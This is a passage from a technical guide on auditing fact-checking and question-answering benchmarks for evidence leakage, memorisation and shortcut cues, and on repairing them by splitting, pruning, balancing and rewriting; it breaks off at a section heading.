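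The same experiment on QuanTemp++, the benchmark of numerical claims, found a gap of only 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The date filter changed little because QuanTemp++ had already restricted its searches to pages from before the claim. The filter kept 91% of the evidence, and 70% of the claims kept exactly the same evidence.

This result doesn't prove that QuanTemp++ is free of hindsight. Its dates come mainly from URLs and search results, so they may repeat the search engine's mistakes. The benchmark also has a leak that checking dates can't reveal. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* explains that a language model wrote the search queries after reading the fact-checker's justification. In the paper's example, the claim is that Narendra Modi broke election rules by speaking at a rally in Howrah. The justification says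 that Howrah voted on a later date, and one of the queries is "locations of Howrah voting". Even if every page found this way predates the claim, the queries used to find it were written with knowledge of the answer.

### An audit in five steps

An auditor can look for leaked evidence in this order, starting with the cheapest check:

1. Remove evidence from fact-checking domains.
2. Compare the remaining evidence with the fact-check article.
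3. Search it for phrases that announce a verdict.
4. Find out when each page was published.
5. Run the verifier again with point-in-time evidence only.

Blocking fact-checking domains misses copies of the verdict on other sites. In MultiFC, 2,268 of the 11,267 claims with detected leaks had no evidence from a listed fact-checking site, only a telltale phrase. One example is a Pinterest page that calls a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will "fake news". If a newspaper has its own fact-checking section, blocking the whole newspaper would discard good evidence. For the *Washington Post*, Glockner and colleagues therefore matched only the part of the address that leads to its fact-checks.

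Comparing the evidence with the fact-check article catches pasted paragraphs, especially if the comparison measures containment, the share of one text that appears in the other. It misses reworded reports and other organisations' rulings on the same claim. It also wrongly flags sources that the article quotes, such as a government page that reveals nothing about the ruling. An auditor therefore has to check which text came first.

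Phrase searches find many of the reworded reports. Glockner and colleagues searched for words such as "debunk", "myth" and "rumor", along with the names of fact-checking sites. Combined with the address search, this gave the right result for 83.9% of the 230 snippets they checked. It typically went wrong by flagging snippets that ruled on a different claim or complained about fake news in general. Such lists also miss many leaks, as the 32 found among 100 supposedly clean claims show, and lists of English words don't work on evidence in other languages.

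A classifier can replace the phrase list. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduces CREDULE, a dataset of 91,632 articles in three classes of similar size: credible news, unreliable news and fact-checks. Its classifier, EVVER-Net, labels 79.5% of articles correctly from the title and 89.0% from the full text. Adding a rating of the publisher's reliability raises these figures to 91.5% and 94.4%. Accuracy may be lower on new fact-checking sites, since the paper describes an 80/10/10 split but doesn't mention keeping publishers in the test set out of the training set. The classifier may partly have learned the house style of PolitiFact, which supplied at least a third of the fact-checks.

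EVVER-Net exposed a serious flaw in FACTIFY, a dataset of claims with images. It classified 95.0% of the documents attached to refuted claims as fact-checks, compared with 6.4% of the other documents. The dataset's builders took the refuting documents from fact-checking sites and the others from news outlets, so the type of document reveals the verdict. The 6.4% is also a rough estimate of the classifier's false alarm rate. The classifier can miss an ordinary news story that mentions a ruling in passing, because the story looks like credible news. Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how removing the flagged evidence changes a verifier's accuracy.

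### What a page's date misses

A page's date can differ from the age of its content, so dating evidence is less objective than it looks. The best measurement of this problem comes from forecasting, a related task in which researchers test models on questions about past events while trying to hide the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages from before each of 393 questions opened. A language model read roughly 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright.

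Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 leaked nothing itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A complete timeline can also leak by omission, since a list of conflicts up to 2025 that includes no US-Iran war shows that there was none by 2024.

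El Lahib and colleagues tested a forecaster on 93 questions and found that leaked answers made it look more accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the most revealing ones. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25, so the clean pages hardly helped. The experiment used only questions for which the search had found the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. Leaks may also inflate accuracy less in claim checking, because many claims concern events that were already over when the claim was made.

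Lu and Setiawan's dates have the same weakness. When a page offered several equally reliable dates, they kept the earliest, so a page that was later updated still counts as old. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand. An archived copy from before the claim is safer than a date because it also preserves the text as it was then.

Even when every page is correctly dated, a search engine's ranking can reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became famous with the Hamas attack of 2023. A similar search for "June 18" mostly returned pages about the date itself.

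All these errors carry over to the final rerun, and its result can also be misread. A small gap doesn't prove that the evidence is clean, because the verifier may not be using it. When Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal features, its accuracy on AVeriTeC was 1.0 point lower with all the evidence than with point-in-time evidence. The same evidence had raised the prompted model's accuracy by 6.3 points.

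A large gap, however, may mean that the remaining evidence can't settle the claim. Of the 100 MultiFC claims that the automatic search had passed, only 15 had unleaked evidence against them. If a verifier has no relevant evidence, "not enough evidence" is the right answer, and a benchmark that still labels the claim "refuted" rewards guessing. An auditor should have people judge a sample of the filtered records and report how many they can still decide.

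### Claims that contain their own verdict

All five steps examine the evidence, so they miss verdicts that appear in the claim itself. Test set builders often copy claims from ClaimReview, a format in which fact-checkers publish a short summary of each claim with its rating. The summary may describe "a fake video of" a politician or call the claim a hoax. *DEFAME* (2024) describes a test set whose builders corrected such wording by hand, for instance by changing "Fact Check: Image from Pakistan falsely claims..." to "Image from Pakistan shows...".

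*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite about 72,000 ClaimReview claims and then to discard those that still exposed the verdict. The second check is worthwhile because the rewriting model is given the fact-check article and may copy its conclusions into the claim. A claim-only baseline is an easy way to find remaining leaks, and the phrase list from step three also works on claims. Neither method can distinguish a leak from a legitimate claim that something is fake, such as "The video of the senator is fake." Deleting "fake" from that claim would reverse its verdict.

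### When an earlier fact-check is fair evidence

Some developers may object that blocking fact-checks makes the test unrealistic, because old rumours keep returning and users want a system to find earlier rulings. Glockner and colleagues agree that fact-check articles are valuable, but they treat matching a claim to an existing ruling as a different task from checking a new one.

The objection is right about returning rumours, but it doesn't justify an unrestricted search on a benchmark. Nearly every claim in a benchmark built from fact-checking archives has a fact-check, since that is how it got there. In use, only some claims do. If $q$ is the share of incoming claims for which the system can find an earlier ruling, its expected accuracy is

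$$A_{\text{use}} = q\,a_{\text{known}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

where $a_{\text{known}}$ is its accuracy on those claims and $a_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on the others. Take invented values of 0.90 and 0.70. If 30% of incoming claims have an earlier ruling, the expected accuracy is 0.76, while an unrestricted test on archived claims would report something close to 0.90. Developers who want credit for finding old rulings should report both accuracies and estimate $q$ from the claims that their users submit.

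For returning rumours, limiting evidence by date is fairer than blocking whole domains. A system checking a rumour that returns in 2021 can legitimately use a 2019 ruling on it, but not the ruling on the 2021 version. The date limit should match when the system would run. A system that checks claims a week after they appear may use that week's news, although evidence published after the claim is not strictly point-in-time. Old rulings also go out of date. If Japan does introduce an ambulance fee, a verifier that copies the earlier ruling on that rumour will call a true claim false.

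## Separating checking from what the model remembers

A source-disjoint split does not change what a large language model learned in pretraining. The pretraining data may include the claim, the fact-check article, the documents behind it, or later news that settled the question, so a correct verdict may come from memory instead of the evidence.

An auditor can easily mistake this memory for a shortcut cue, as with the claim-only scores of large models. It can also look like source overlap, because documents shared by many records are often widely cited ones, which are the most likely to be in a model's pretraining data. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

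| Explanation | Which verifiers benefit | What should remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Source overlap | Those trained or tuned on the benchmark | A source-disjoint split |
| Shortcut cue | Mostly those trained on the benchmark, including bag-of-words models | Rewording the claims without the cue |
| Memory | Large pretrained models, even without any training on the benchmark | Claims that depend on facts newer than the pretraining data |

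### The no-evidence baseline

The easiest control is to give a model the claims alone, without training it on the benchmark. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) did this with five open-weight models in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, then added the reference evidence. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

| Dataset | Claim only | With reference evidence | Gain in points |
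|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 | 14–20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 1–8 |
| HOVER | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 | 1–10 |

Checking is easiest to measure on FEVEROUS. Its sample has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, so guessing scores 0.50, and evidence helps every model a lot. The paper's recall figures imply that about 70% of the ClimateFEVER claims have the same verdict, so the models may know fewer of the answers than they seem to. The weakest model's 0.72 is hardly better than always giving the most common verdict. On HOVER, the gains from evidence are small probably because the task is too hard for the models, which do badly even with the evidence.

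The accuracy a model gains from evidence doesn't measure how much it checks, because evidence can also lower the accuracy it gets from memory. When Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 evidence from a simple word-based search, its accuracy on their AVeriTeC sample fell from 81.0% to 38.1%. Search agents that answer factual questions show the same pattern in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026). Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection from which every supporting document had been removed.

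Claims that a model repeatedly gets wrong without evidence are more informative. If the model gets them right once it has the evidence, neither memory nor a cue in the claim explains the success. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is less reliable. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites work on company earnings calls in which such instructions did not fully remove the influence of later knowledge.

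The no-evidence baseline also needs rerunning for every new model. In *ClaimCheck*, GPT-4o got 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims right without evidence, far below Claude's 81.0%, though the samples differ. When the baseline is high, evidence may add little. On AVeriTeC, Lu and Setiawan measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy at 75.3% without evidence and 78.2% with point-in-time evidence, although more than half of the claims had no such evidence.

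### Comparing the model's fact-check with the human one

A no-evidence score doesn't reveal which facts the model knows. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, therefore ask the model to write them down:

1. The model writes a fact-check article about the claim from memory.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the evidence statements from this article and from the human fact-checker's article.
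3. A program pairs statements from the two articles, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. The program divides this total by the number of human statements and flags the claim if the result reaches a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{|E|}\max_{M}\sum_{(\tilde e,\,e)\in M} f(\tilde e, e)$$

where $E$ is the set of human statements, $M$ is a pairing, and $f$ is the similarity between a model statement $\tilde e$ and a human statement $e$. Suppose the human article has two statements and the model's best matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. The score is then 0.8. If the human article has two more statements, which the model matches only at 0.2 each, the score falls to 0.5.

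He et al. use three measures of similarity, one based on matching words (threshold 0.25) and two on embeddings (threshold 0.6). They count a claim as contaminated only if it meets all three thresholds. To set the embedding threshold, two annotators labelled 180 claims, and at 0.6 the two embedding measures agreed with their labels on 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims.

They applied the method to 901 claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. Each model then checked the claims with DEFAME, a system that searches the web. The table compares results on flagged and unflagged claims, with gaps in percentage points. The last column is the share of flagged claims times the accuracy gap, as in the overlap identity.

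| Model | Knowledge cut-off | Claims flagged | Macro-F1 gap | Accuracy gap | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 4.87 | 8.16 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 9.59 | 9.60 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 8.57 | 10.50 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 11.34 | 7.78 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 2.22 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
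| Qwen3.5-122B | Unknown | 29.30% | 10.31 | 10.88 | 3.2 |

The largest gap, 11.34 points of macro-F1, is the difference between flagged and unflagged claims, though He et al. describe it as inflation. Because the flagged group is smaller, memory would raise overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 points even if it caused the whole accuracy gap. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are not statistically significant.

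Memory may not cause the whole gap, because claims that rest on well-documented facts are also easier for anyone to check with a search engine. He and colleagues found that two of the models tried fewer new angles when searching for evidence on flagged claims, which fits both explanations. To separate them, an auditor could test each model on claims flagged only for other models. If it does just as well on those, the claims are probably easier to check.

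The comparison between models is also shaky. He and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Flash has the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on unflagged ones. But GPT-5.2 leads the next two models by at most 0.31 points, and the unflagged claims differ from model to model. They also compared all six models on the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model. DeepSeek had the highest macro-F1, 55.93%, but only 19 of these claims are supported, so the ranking is uncertain. Always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate on these claims than any of the models.

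Memory can also help a system find evidence, even if the system bases its verdict only on what it finds. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a language model writes an imagined document about the claim and uses it as a search query. With GPT-4o-mini and one such method, 75.8% of the documents for FEVER claims contained a sentence that followed from the reference evidence. For these claims, the top five search results included 40.5% of the reference evidence, compared with 23.8% for the other claims. An ordinary word search found 31% across all claims. The paper doesn't report the word search's results for the two groups separately, so evidence for the second group may simply be harder to find.

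### New claims that rest on old facts

A claim can appear after a model's knowledge cut-off and still depend on facts from before the cut-off. In November 2025, people claimed that Ronald Reagan had signed a law on emergency medical care in 1986, which he did. In December 2025, people claimed that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Sometimes a model has to combine old facts. In November 2025, people claimed that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so he would be ineligible. This makes the claim implausible but doesn't refute it, since an ineligible person can still announce a run.

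The table of flagged claims suggests that such general knowledge matters more than recent news. GPT-4o-mini has the oldest known cut-off, almost two years before GPT-5.2's, but it had more flagged claims. If the method mainly detected knowledge of recent events, GPT-5.2 should have had more. The highest shares are harder to interpret because Qwen3.5-122B's cut-off is unknown, and it may have been trained on some of the fact-check articles. Among the models with known cut-offs, the highest share is 22.97%.

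"Contaminated" usually means that test material was in the training data. He and colleagues use it for any claim whose evidence the model can largely reproduce from memory, because they want to test whether a system can find evidence about new events. That is a reasonable aim, but the word suggests a fault in the data. *LiveBrowseComp* explicitly separates contamination from broad knowledge, noting that models can use the latter to answer even uncontaminated questions. In finance, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) separates knowledge of what happened right after a news story from general knowledge of the company.

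"Answerable from memory" would be a better label for the flagged claims. A model that has memorized the minimum age of senators can still use that fact to check next month's claims, so this part of its score isn't inflated. It becomes misleading only if a developer presents the score as a measure of how well the model uses evidence. Memorizing the fact-checker's verdict does inflate the score, because no verdict exists yet when a new claim appears.

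The method can't show which kind of knowledge a model used. A fluent model can also write a plausible fact-check without having read anything about the claim. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that evidence of memorisation needs a matched baseline for how predictable a text is in general. Here, the baseline could be the model's scores on claims about similar topics that depend entirely on facts from after its cut-off. Long articles can also raise the score, because extra statements create more possible matches and aren't penalised.

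### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tested memory by replacing the names, places and dates in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. Qwen3-14B judged 2,554 claims without evidence, first in their original form and then with the placeholders. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.710 to 0.678, but its recall on supported claims fell from 0.421 to 0.131. The counts of correct verdicts below, which are approximate because they come from rounded recall figures, show why accuracy changed so little despite the drop in recall.

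| Claims | Original | Names hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (819) | 345 | 107 | −238 |
| Refuted (1,735) | 1,468 | 1,626 | +158 |
| All (2,554) | 1,813 | 1,733 | −80 |

Without the names, the model answered "false" much more often. It lost most of its correct verdicts on supported claims but gained many on refuted ones, which are twice as common. Macro-F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.502, but accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect of the names. The language model phi-4 behaved similarly, and its recall on supported claims fell from 0.277 to 0.039.

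Hiding names leaves most of the wording intact, including phrases such as "did not", so the large drop is evidence that Qwen3-14B's verdicts on supported claims don't come mainly from such phrases. But it doesn't prove that the model remembered outcomes, because hiding names also removes information. As in the word-deletion tests, a person often couldn't judge the edited text either. For example, one claim was that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. The program mistook the disease for a person, so the edited claim was about an unnamed country developing a vaccine to fight somebody. The model's probability for "true" reasonably fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

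To estimate the effect of lost information, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL. Its training text dates from 2017 or earlier, before 97.5% of the claims, so it can't have memorized their outcomes. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when they replaced the names with placeholders. This shows that placeholders don't make every model more likely to answer "false".

GPT-2-XL's results can't show how removing names would affect a capable model that didn't know the outcomes. Its accuracy on the original claims was 0.606, below the majority-class baseline of 0.679. It hardly used the information in the names, so removing them couldn't lower its accuracy much. Lu and Setiawan subtract its change from Qwen's and get a difference of 0.582. That number can't be the share of supported claims that Qwen had remembered, because Qwen got only 0.421 of them right before the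 names were removed. Most of the rest comes from GPT-2-XL's shift towards answering "true".

Lu and Setiawan also point out that Qwen's average probability for "true" fell by 0.279 on supported claims but only by 0.089 on refuted ones. They argue that a general drift towards "false" would affect both equally. However, the model had rarely answered "true" on refuted claims, so that probability had less room to fall. Hiding the names removed 69% of its correct "true" answers and 59% of its wrong ones, a much smaller contrast. Memory probably explains part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

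Research on financial texts supports this caution. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that hiding names and numbers made models' predictions worse because it removed useful information, and that losing knowledge of later events did not explain the difference. A recent model trained to know little might be a better control than GPT-2-XL. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which placeholders replace most names, although 10% to 13% of the mentions remain.

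An auditor can avoid much of the information loss by supplying evidence with each claim and replacing each name the same way in both, so that the claim can still be checked. Replacing names only in the claim would not work, because a statement that is true of Russia may be false of Portugal.

### Refreshed benchmarks

Another control is to keep collecting claims that are newer than the models. VeriTaS adds 1,000 claims every quarter, half of them true. Rothermel and colleagues consider only the latest quarter generally suitable for comparing models. They score verdicts from −1 to 1 and report the average squared error, which is about 1 for a model that always answers "uncertain". For models without web search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their knowledge cut-offs to more than 0.8 on later claims.

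Newer claims might be harder, but this is less of a concern in VeriTaS because the models have different cut-offs and each one's error rises after its own cut-off. The error also rises when Rothermel and colleagues use only claims without images or videos. Results elsewhere are mixed. One earlier study cited by He and colleagues found no abrupt drop after the cut-off, and another found a drop only for true claims.

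A model can still classify new claims correctly without looking for evidence. Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled 81.4% of the claims from early 2026 as false, uncertain or true without searching. These claims date from about a year after its training cut-off, so it can't have memorised the verdicts. It may have relied on general knowledge, the plausibility of the claims or signs of manipulation in the images and videos.

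VeriTaS may also contain shortcut cues. Fact-checkers rarely write about true claims, so language models produced nearly all of its true claims by correcting false ones. Rothermel and colleagues compared these with 147 original true claims and found that models did not do consistently better on the corrected ones. They tested only prompted models, though, and a verifier fine-tuned on earlier quarters might learn to recognise the corrections. Training a bag-of-words model on those quarters would be a quick way to test for this. VeriTaS also depends on fact-checkers continuing to use ClaimReview.

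*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a monthly benchmark, relies less on fact-checkers. A language model wrote 4,392 real, fake and ambiguous claims about news events from November 2025, and people then reviewed them. The verifier receives evidence that ends three days before the event, on the day itself or three days after. In one mode, the correct answer is "ambiguous" whenever the available evidence can't settle the claim. This applies to 84% of the claims at the earliest cutoff, so a model that confidently answers "real" or "fake" then is often guessing. The claims are in English, and because a model wrote them, they may contain cues that real rumours don't.

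LiveFact also includes a version that uses fictional names in both the claims and the evidence. Xu and colleagues trained models on the benchmark's answers to test whether this version detects memorization. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B with the latest evidence.

| Model | Original names | Fictional names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.0% | 71.4% | 5.6 |
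| After this training | 99.9% | 84.8% | 15.1 |

The gap grows clearly, so the test can detect heavy memorisation. But even the original model loses 5.6 points, which an auditor could mistake for memorisation. The trained model still scores 13 points higher than the original with fictional names, so changing the names doesn't remove everything it gained. Xu and colleagues also combine the gap with the share of verdicts that change, which they put at 1.53% for the original model. That share can't be right, because at least 5.6% of the verdicts must change for accuracy to fall by 5.6 points, so the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

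Neither benchmark checks whether a new claim depends on new facts, but *LiveBrowseComp* does this for its questions. For each page from the past 90 days that a question relies on, reviewers look for an older page with the same information. If they find older substitutes for all of them, they discard the question. No model answered more than 2% of the remaining questions without searching. The same review would remove claims like the one about the walrus, although a claim checker can't score that low because it chooses from only a few verdicts and can often guess correctly.

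## Repairing the benchmark and reporting the score

When an audit finds shared sources or shortcut cues, the builder can delete, rearrange, rewrite or replace records. The best choice depends on the fault and on whether other teams can retrain their verifiers.

| Repair | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delete overlapping training records | The test keeps its size and difficulty | Every fine-tuned verifier needs retraining |
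| Delete overlapping test records | Old predictions only need rescoring | The test shrinks, and its mix of topics and verdicts may change |
| Split again by source | Later users start with clean parts | Old scores are no longer comparable, and old models may have trained on the new test records |
| Prune items that carry cues | The remaining text and verdicts are the originals | Good items go too, and unmeasured cues stay |
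| Balance or rewrite items | The topics stay | Someone must check the new verdicts, and new text can bring new cues |
| Collect new records | Also helps against memory | Expensive, and the same collection method brings back the same cues |

Deleting the overlapping test records is the quickest way to repair source overlap, and it suits a large test set with little overlap. In CARE-XAI it would remove a third of the test set. Deleting the overlapping training records is better when the builder controls all the training, but nobody can make outside teams discard data they already have.

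A new split is the most thorough repair for a benchmark that people will keep using. After Hossain and colleagues re-split BioDivergence by article, their model's F1 on contextual contradictions fell from 0.521 to 0.401. They attribute the drop to article overlap in the old split, but some of it may have other causes, because the new test set also contains different pairs in a different mix. They keep the old split only for comparison with earlier results.

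### Why debiasing the verifier leaves the test unrepaired

Developers can also try to stop a verifier from learning a cue during training, either by giving less weight to examples that can be solved from the cue alone or by discounting the predictions of a model that sees only the cue. This may produce a better verifier, but *Judging by the Cover* points out that it doesn't repair the evaluation set.

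The unrepaired test can penalise the better verifier. In FEVER, for example, "did not" usually marks a refuted claim. A verifier that has learned to ignore the phrase must check each claim that contains it, while a rival can answer "refuted" and usually be right. If the first verifier makes more mistakes on these claims, it will rank lower. Even if one team trains its verifier to ignore the cue, other teams' verifiers can still use it.

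### Audit-Prune, step by step

*Judging by the Cover* repairs TruthfulQA with a procedure called Audit-Prune. It works on pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the answers.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues that the classifier uses.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the classifier and measure its AUC with grouped cross-validation.
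5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the AUC is at or below a target.
6. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that keep the AUC at or below the target, until no more fit.

The score of pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for feature $f$. The gap $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the feature's value in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the feature's average over all correct answers minus its average over all incorrect ones, in the same units. The last factor is 1 if the two gaps have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so a feature counts only if the pair follows the dataset-wide pattern.

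The example is an invented question about what happens if you whistle indoors at night. The correct answer is "No, nothing happens to you", and the incorrect answer is "You will probably attract snakes to your home". The weights, standard deviations and dataset-wide gaps behind this table are also invented.

| Feature | Correct | Incorrect | Gap in standard deviations | Dataset-wide gap | Weight | Contribution |
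|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a negation | 1 | 0 | +2.5 | Positive | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Negation words | 2 | 0 | +4.0 | Positive | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| Share of hedging words | 0 | 0.125 | −5.0 | Positive | 0.2 | 0 |
| Number of words | 5 | 8 | −1.0 | Positive | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average word length | 4.2 | 4.75 | −0.5 | Negative | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Share of distinct words | 1 | 1 | 0 | Negative | 0.1 | 0 |

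The pair scores 3.65, nearly all of it from the two negation words in the correct answer, so it would be an early candidate for removal. If the negations had been in the incorrect answer instead, they would have added nothing to the score. Audit-Prune therefore removes pairs until negation no longer helps much to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than removing all negation from the benchmark.

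### From 790 pairs to 476

With a target AUC of 0.53, Audit-Prune reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, including 89 that its last step had put back. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and its accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Refitting matters a lot. A simpler version that scored all pairs once, without refitting, and removed them in order of score never got the AUC below 0.583.

The procedure doesn't always find the largest possible set. It kept 536 pairs at a target of 0.56 but only 497 at the looser target of 0.57, so a builder should try several targets.

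The AUC of 0.528 is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the procedure stops only when this number is low enough. The paper reports it as a post-selection estimate, and its 95% interval, from 0.503 to 0.557, doesn't correct for that selection.

The paper also checks whether pruning changes how the benchmark ranks models. Across 14 open-weight models, rankings on the pruned set of 476 pairs and on the full set have a Spearman correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Fifty random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them were below 0.915, so pruning disturbs the ranking slightly more than a typical random cut of the same size. The small difference is reassuring for continuity, but it can't show that the repair succeeded, because a good repair should change the order if some models had gained more from the cues than others.

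A more informative check uses 131 new pairs that reverse the cues by putting negation and hedging in the false answers. Nine classifiers built on language models' embeddings were each trained on the full TruthfulQA and, separately, on the pruned version. Five did significantly better on the new pairs after training on the pruned version. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. It had clearly learned the cues from the full set, and the second score suggests that it also learned some of them from the pruned set.

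### Adversarial filtering with embeddings

The older method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of common-sense reasoning. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes it in more detail. AFLite uses a pretrained model to turn every item into an embedding once. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and uses them to predict the labels of the remaining items. It removes the items that the classifiers most often get right and repeats the process on the rest.

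AFLite can find cues that nobody thought to list. Filtering the inference dataset SNLI with AFLite lowered the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%.

But the embeddings usually cover the whole input, so it is hard to tell whether an item was predictable because the classifier used a cue or because the item was easy to understand. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

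*Judging by the Cover* compares AFLite and Audit-Prune on TruthfulQA. With 476 pairs left, the six-feature AUC is 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it uses the measure that Audit-Prune minimises. A fair comparison would need a probe that neither method had used.

AFLite is also risky for a test that people use to compare models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the evaluation parts of four datasets with embeddings from 18 models (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*). The ranking of the tested models changed depending on whose embeddings were used, and a model tended to do especially badly on a set filtered with its own embeddings. Some of these ranking changes are probably noise, because strong filters pushed many scores close to chance.

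They also found that the filter keeps too many items on which annotators disagree. The same could easily happen in claim checking, because a claim with a wrong verdict is hard to predict, so the filter keeps it and it makes up a larger share of the remaining test. Builders should therefore correct the labels before pruning.

### What pruning can damage

Pruning can remove valid hard cases. A model that believes the superstition about whistling gets the invented pair wrong, so the pair tests what TruthfulQA is meant to test. Audit-Prune would still remove it early because of its wording. In a claim-checking benchmark, pruning could similarly remove true statements about what somebody did not do.

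Pruning can also change the mix of topics. *Judging by the Cover* calls its pruning broad because all 37 categories keep at least one pair, but the counts are very uneven. Only 1 of 10 politics pairs and 6 of 22 superstition pairs remain, compared with all 11 pairs whose answer depends on location. A model that is good at rejecting superstitions gets less credit for that on the pruned version.

Pruning a benchmark can change its mix of questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) pruned 54% of VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos, to remove questions that a model could answer without watching. Among questions about relative direction, they removed 85.7% of the medium ones but only 2.3% of the easy ones. They released the pruned set as a separate benchmark, which is sensible whenever pruning changes the mix this much.

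They also tested whether pruning did more than make the benchmark smaller. One model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. Pruning widened this gap to 16.7 points, while randomly removing the same number of questions left it at 12.4. When an automatic procedure removed the same share of every question type, the gap rose only to 14.1, so preserving the mix of question types reduced the benefit in this case. An auditor of a claim-checking benchmark could run the same test on the gap between accuracy with evidence and accuracy on the claim alone.

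Filtering a benchmark against one model can also leave shortcuts that another model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four answer options for each question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov removed every question that it got right at least five times, which left 8,128. From the options alone, Haiku then got 20.4% of the remaining questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5%.

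GPT-5.6 may know more law, so its success doesn't prove that the remaining options contain stylistic cues. But even after filtering, a stronger model can succeed on the test without seeing the question. Pruning with a few surface features, by contrast, won't remove a claim just because a model knows the facts, but it misses every cue those features don't cover.

### Balancing and rewriting

Balancing adds records until a cue occurs equally often with each verdict. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't remove all cues. For example, if "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "not good" and "very bad" are negative, each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs. If the builder also balances all combinations of words, the text contains no information about the label, so a model can't learn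 to predict the label from it.

This argument is less of a problem for claim checking with evidence, because a builder can balance the whole claim by pairing it with evidence for each verdict, as VitaminC typically does. The evidence still determines the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing stops models from learning useful default assumptions about the world, but that matters more for training data than for a test of whether a verifier uses its evidence.

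Rewriting can remove a cue from every record without losing any, but it can also introduce the opposite cue. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong answers instead of filtering the questions, accuracy without seeing the question fell to 16.8%. A score this far below chance is also evidence of a leak, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks right.

### Auditing again with other features

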